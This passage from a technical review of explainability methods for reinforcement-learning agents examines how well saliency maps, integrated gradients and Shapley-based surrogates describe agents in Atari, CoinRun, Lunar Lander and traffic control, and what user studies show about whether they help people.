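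The second claim concerned Amidar, a game in which the agent travels along passages while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the agent's own character, so the agent may have used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues repeatedly reset the score to zero, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, typically because it died early, while the highlight on the score hardly changed. For maps made by hiding whole objects, the correlations between changes in reward and changes in the highlight were only 0.04 to 0.27. The maps correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but they didn't show which changes would harm it.

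The third claim was that the Amidar agent notices nearby enemies and so avoids them. Over 1,000 frames, the strength of the highlight on an enemy had little relation to the enemy's distance from the agent, and moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on it. So the maps don't show the agent watching for nearby enemies. The agent may still avoid them, because the experiment measured only the highlight and not whether the agent moved away.

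Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them. Shapley values and integrated gradients may highlight different pixels than saliency maps do, but a user who infers from those pixels alone that the agent is aiming at or avoiding something still has an untested hypothesis.

### What an intervention must hold fixed

Such experiments are easier with agents than with most classifiers because many agents learn in a simulator. A user can set the simulator's state, generate the matching observation, and see how the agent acts and what happens afterward. With an image classifier, a user can change the pixels of a photograph, but usually has no program that produces the photograph the camera would have taken if one object had been elsewhere. Agents that work only in the physical world, or on a website that can't be reset, also lack this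 advantage.

The user has to decide whether to edit the observation or the state. Feeding the lander a false height shows how it would respond to a broken altimeter, while raising the lander itself shows how it would respond to being higher. The next action may be the same in both cases, but the later ones will differ because only the raised lander has further to fall.

An edit can also change more than the user intended. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, a term from research on causality. If an agent receives four recent frames and the user moves the ball only in the newest one, the ball's apparent speed changes too. To change only its position, the user has to move it by the same amount in all four frames. Sometimes the user can't change one feature alone. A lander on the ground can't be higher while its legs still touch the ground, so the user has to change height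 and leg contact together and report their combined effect.

Testing an agent with a memory needs more care, because the memory may still hold the situation from before the edit. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions wouldn't work well on such agents. The user can restore the same memory before each test, but the result then shows how the agent responds to a sudden change.

For single decisions, it is better to compare action probabilities than sampled actions, which vary by chance. For whole episodes, starting both versions from the same state with the same random numbers removes some of the random variation. But once the agent acts differently, the two episodes may use those numbers differently, so a reliable estimate then requires averaging over many pairs of episodes.

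For a small agent, these tests can take less computation than an attribution. Trying 20 values for each of the lander's eight features takes 160 runs of the policy, while exact Shapley values need 256 coalitions, most of which require many runs. But changing one feature at a time misses the effect of the two leg indicators when either one is enough to keep the engines off. Testing every pair of features at 20 values each would catch this, but would take 11,200 runs.

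When an observation has thousands of pixels, users have to choose which objects to test, and attributions can help them choose. Users should also test a few low-ranked features, because policy D reacts to speed as strongly as policy A does, even though speed has zero attribution for policy D.

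## What have attributions revealed about trained agents, and do they help people?

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made one of the most thorough uses of integrated gradients on an agent. They studied an agent that plays the platform game CoinRun, then edited its network to check what they had inferred from the attributions.

### The CoinRun agent

In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates each level at random, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. Its network has no memory and receives a single 64 by 64 pixel image, in which two shaded squares in the corner show the agent's velocity. The network outputs the probabilities of nine actions and a value estimate. Because the only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, the value estimate is in effect the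 discounted probability of completing the level.

Hilton and colleagues mainly explained the value estimate, so in SVERL's terms they computed prediction attributions. They divided it among the activations of a hidden layer instead of among the pixels. If $A(x)$ gives the layer's activations for image $x$, and $F$ is the rest of the network, the attributions are

$$\int_0^1 \nabla F\bigl(\alpha A(x)\bigr)\,d\alpha \odot A(x)$$

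where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. This is the usual formula with a baseline of zero activations. The attributions add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, where $V(x)$ is the value estimate. A baseline of zero means that the layer has detected nothing, which is easier to interpret than a black frame, though perhaps no real frame produces it. Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral with only ten steps.

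The layer has 32 channels at each position in the image, too many for a user to follow. Hilton and colleagues therefore applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which summarises data as mixtures of a few patterns, to the attributions from a few thousand frames. Each pattern is a weighted combination of channels. They labelled each pattern by hand, for example as "coin" or "enemy moving left", after looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly. The labels are approximate, since the coin pattern also responded strongly to the white velocity square that appears when the agent moves right at full speed.

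#### Failures and false alarms

The agent fails about one level in 200. Hilton and colleagues stepped through several failures with the attributions displayed beside the game and could usually see what had gone wrong. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the agent drifted too far to the right and hit the buzzsaw when it reappeared. In another, the platform where the agent was going to land moved out of view, and the agent fell short. An agent with a memory could have avoided both mistakes.

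They also searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value estimate predicted. In one case, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent itself for a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

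#### Blinding the agent

These explanations are plausible, but Hilton and colleagues chose the examples by hand. To test the patterns more rigorously, they changed the network so that later layers no longer received one of them. For a pattern with direction $v$, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

which removes the part of the activations that points along $v$. They then ran each network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels it failed, by cause.

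| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw pattern | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the pattern for enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Without the buzzsaw pattern, the agent hit buzzsaws about 34 times as often and did no worse at anything else. This is strong evidence that the agent uses the pattern to avoid buzzsaws. The attributions explained only the agent's value estimate, but this test measured its actions.

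The agent does use this pattern to detect buzzsaws, but it also has other ways of detecting them, which the attributions missed. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network hit a buzzsaw in 32.20% of levels. Removing the pattern therefore produced only about 39% of the extra failures that invisible buzzsaws did. Repeating the edit raised this to at most around 50% without harming the agent's other abilities.

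The second edit was less precise. Hilton and colleagues report no statistically measurable effect on other abilities, but the number of levels the agent failed because of enemies moving right rose from about 12 to 97, too large an increase to be chance. They note that enemies can change direction, so some of these may have been moving left when the agent needed to see them.

The edits show that the patterns matter, but they don't show that the attributions have the right sizes or signs. The buzzsaw pattern sometimes had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlations in the game cause this. For example, the end of a level always has both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when they appear. A network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1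 for the wall, and predict equally well. In the second case, a negative attribution for the wall would be faithful to the network, but a user might wrongly conclude that the agent treats walls as a danger.

#### Why the number of levels mattered

The method worked much less well on agents trained on few levels. Hilton and colleagues varied the number of training levels and trained two networks for each number. Two researchers then rated how many of each network's patterns made sense. On average, the researchers accepted 20% of the patterns with 100 training levels, 14% with 1,000 and 84% with 100,000. The share of unseen levels that the agents completed rose from 63% with 100 training levels to 99% with 100,000.

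The ratings are rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5% of the patterns and the other 8.75%. The raters could also partly guess how many levels each network had been trained on, and Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis that varied training leads to interpretable features "highly unproven". Still, the attributions of an agent trained on 100 levels were informative. They highlighted irrelevant background objects, and the value estimate rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that the network had memorised how long the level would take. Testing the agent on new levels would reveal this memorisation more directly.

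### The coin that the agent ignored

The attributions gave the coin a positive share of the value estimate, but that does not mean the agent was trying to reach it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested CoinRun agents whose training levels always had the coin at the end. When the researchers moved the coin to a random accessible place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The network that Hilton and colleagues had published did the same.

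This doesn't prove that the original attributions were wrong. In training, a visible coin always meant that the end of the level was near, so it predicted success whether the policy was heading for the coin or for the far wall. When the researchers recomputed the attributions on levels with moved coins, the coin's share was generally no longer positive. However, they also derived new patterns from those levels, which may explain part of the change.

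The agents weren't completely indifferent to the coin either. They missed it less often than they missed an invisible coin, which they could only reach by accident. Training on levels with randomly placed coins made agents pursue the coin more reliably. Editing the game was enough to answer a question about the agents' aim that the attributions had left open.

### Traffic lights, cars and landers

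Engineers have mostly applied SHAP to agents that control physical systems, hoping to make them acceptable for real use. Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, studied agents that choose which streams of traffic get a green light, including at signalled roundabouts. They argue that such agents need explanations before cities can adopt them. Kwesiga, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, still describe the opacity of deep networks as a challenge for traffic control.

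*Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan, 2021) uses SHAP to show how each feature affected each action of a Q-learning agent. It also reports a 21% improvement in travel time. This improvement is evidence that the controller works but not that the explanations are correct, because travel time would be the same if the attributions were wrong.

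Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, used SHAP to explain an agent that controls a vehicle's acceleration and braking. They wanted to justify the agent's behaviour while keeping standard deep reinforcement learning methods. The agent's action is a continuous quantity rather than a discrete choice, so SHAP can divide it among the features directly. If the attributions suggest that the car is braking because of a low speed limit, a user can check by giving the network a higher limit.

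*ReShap* applies SHAP to three Lunar Lander agents, trained with PPO, DQN and A2C respectively. Vertical velocity had the largest average absolute attribution for all three. Height came second for PPO and DQN, and horizontal position for A2C. The researchers note that this fits the intuition that controlling descent speed is central to landing. But any competent lander has to control its descent, so the match provides little evidence that the attributions describe these particular networks. The production-scheduling study had the same weakness.

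Attributions were more revealing for the A2C agents in two Atari games, where every feature had a share close to zero. The Ms Pac-Man agent took the same action in all 173,506 recorded steps, and the RoadRunner agent repeated a single action in all 278,159. The attributions correctly showed that the observations made no difference to these agents, though counting their actions would have been a quicker way to find this out.

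### From attributions to a readable policy

*From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) uses Shapley values to build a simple policy that people can read, instead of leaving them with thousands of separate charts. The method is called SILVER, short for Shapley value-based Interpretable Policy via Explanation Regression. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) describes the method's steps and extends it to agents with more than two actions.

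SILVER first computes a list of Shapley values for each recorded state, with one value per feature. It groups these lists into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, it looks for a state whose list is about equally far from both centres. It treats these states as the boundary between two actions and fits a linear formula to them.

SILVER's weak step is its assumption that a point between two clusters marks a change of action. Suppose a deterministic agent has two actions, −1 and +1, and takes each half the time. By efficiency, the Shapley values in every state sum to the chosen action minus the average action, which is 0, so they sum to −1 or +1. A point on the border should have a sum of 0, but no recorded state has that sum. SILVER can only take the closest available state, which may be far from any state where the agent switches actions.

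On Cart Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, SILVER's formula for a PPO agent is

$$f = -0.193x - 0.523\dot{x} - \theta - \dot{\theta} + 0.0014$$

Here $x$ is the cart's position, $\theta$ is the pole's angle, and the dots mark their velocities. The sign of $f$ determines the direction of the push. The formula is easy to read. *ReShap* reports that its corresponding formula performed comparably, but that formula gives the angle 6.5 times as much weight as the angular velocity, while SILVER's weights them equally. The formulas may come from separately trained agents. Even so, many linear rules can balance a pole, so good performance alone doesn't show that a rule resembles the agent's own.

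#### More than two actions

With many actions, a state can lie near several clusters. Qian and Zhao therefore run the original agent on each boundary state and fit trees and regression models to the actions it chooses. This leaves very little training data, because there is only one boundary state for each pair of actions. Ms Pac-Man, with nine actions, has 36 boundary states, and RoadRunner, with 18, has 153.

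Some of these surrogates played well without imitating the agent closely. In RoadRunner, a decision tree scored higher than the DQN agent it was meant to explain, although the two chose the same action in only 54.7% of states. The tree may be a useful player, but it explains the agent's decisions badly because it disagrees with nearly half of them. Conversely, a logistic regression in Ms Pac-Man agreed with the PPO agent in 82.9% of states but played poorly.

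ReShap no longer uses the boundary states and trains its surrogates on every state and action recorded in 1,000 episodes. It still computes Shapley values to describe what the agent responds to, but it doesn't use them to fit the surrogates, so the returns below are evidence about imitation, not about Shapley values. Each is a percentage of the original agent's return, and the table omits the two A2C agents that always took the same action.

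| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

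Linear regression fails because it predicts an action's numeric label as if it were a quantity. The DQN lander again shows that a model can imitate the agent more closely yet perform worse. The tree chose the agent's action in 78% of states and logistic regression in 73%, but logistic regression earned over four times as much reward.

The researchers tested the full trees but cut the printed ones to three levels, so the trees that earned these returns are also larger than the ones people can read. Part of the printed PPO tree for Lunar Lander makes good sense. It fires the main engine if vertical velocity is at most −0.1 and angular velocity is at most 0.02. For the Atari games, the tree's inputs are 16 numbers computed by a neural network, with no known meaning. A language model's explanation of one Ms Pac-Man decision is that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold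 and two other features were below theirs. A reader can't tell from this whether the agent was fleeing a ghost or chasing a pellet.

### Do people understand agents better?

Puri and colleagues tested saliency maps on 40 chess players rated 1600 to 2000. The players solved 15 puzzles, each with no map or a map from one of three methods: SARFA, the blurring method's formula, or an earlier method by Iyer and colleagues that uses the change in the chosen move's Q value.

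| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

SARFA's maps helped, while the other two methods' maps seem to have been worse than no map. Puri and colleagues observed that maps made with the blurring method's formula often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. They write that Iyer and colleagues' maps were marginally better than no map, but this contradicts the table. They also claim that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and cut the time by 31% compared with existing methods, but these figures don't match the results for either of the other two methods.

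The task also measured how useful the maps were as hints, rather than how well people understood the agent. Each puzzle has one correct move, and a good map of a strong chess program's choice highlights the pieces involved in that move. A player could use the map to solve the puzzle without learning anything about how the program chooses moves or when it makes mistakes. In a separate comparison, three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched their choices best, but the experts may not consider the same pieces as the program.

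Greydanus and colleagues came closer to testing people's understanding. They showed their blurring maps to non-experts and reported that the maps made these viewers better at reasoning about Atari agents.

The studies of readable surrogates asked people to predict the surrogate's action, not the original agent's. Qian and Zhao gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning a decision tree for Ms Pac-Man and four game states, asked which action the tree would choose, and recorded accuracy, response time and trust. This tests whether people can follow the tree, but to show that it improves their understanding of the agent, the researchers would have to ask what the agent would do and compare the answers with those of people who hadn't seen the tree.

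*ReShap* describes a similar study with 50 participants, but the study appears to have tested Qian and Zhao's older tree instead of ReShap's own. Its four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, and Qian and Zhao's tree splits on those features at values in the thousands. ReShap's tree for this agent starts with feature 13, which the questions don't provide, so participants couldn't have used that tree.

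#### Shapley values in front of fraud analysts

None of these user studies tested whether Shapley values or integrated gradients help people understand an agent. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) did test Shapley values on people, but for classifiers instead of agents. The 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from five datasets on risks such as fraud, bad credit and maternal illness. For each case, they saw a model's score, either alone or with a chart showing one of eight versions of the Shapley value. They decided whether the case was risky and rated their confidence. The data cover 3,735 reviews.

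The table shows results for five versions. The odds ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version with no explanation, so 1 means no difference. The odds ratios for clarity compare each version with the average explanation.

| Version of the Shapley value | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Baseline of averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
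| Marginal removal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal removal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional removal | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but with standard errors of about 0.2, a modest benefit or harm remains possible. Confidence rose clearly with conditional removal, with a baseline of averages, and with counterfactual cases as baselines. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Higher confidence without better decisions is a warning sign of this bias, but direct evidence would have to show that the charts made people follow the model more often when it was wrong.

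Fidelity scores did not predict which versions people found clear. The version with a baseline of zeros did best on a deletion test, and a version that draws its replacements only from cases with particular model outputs did best on an insertion test. Participants rated these two the least clear of the eight versions. Charts that concentrated the credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume such charts are easier to use.
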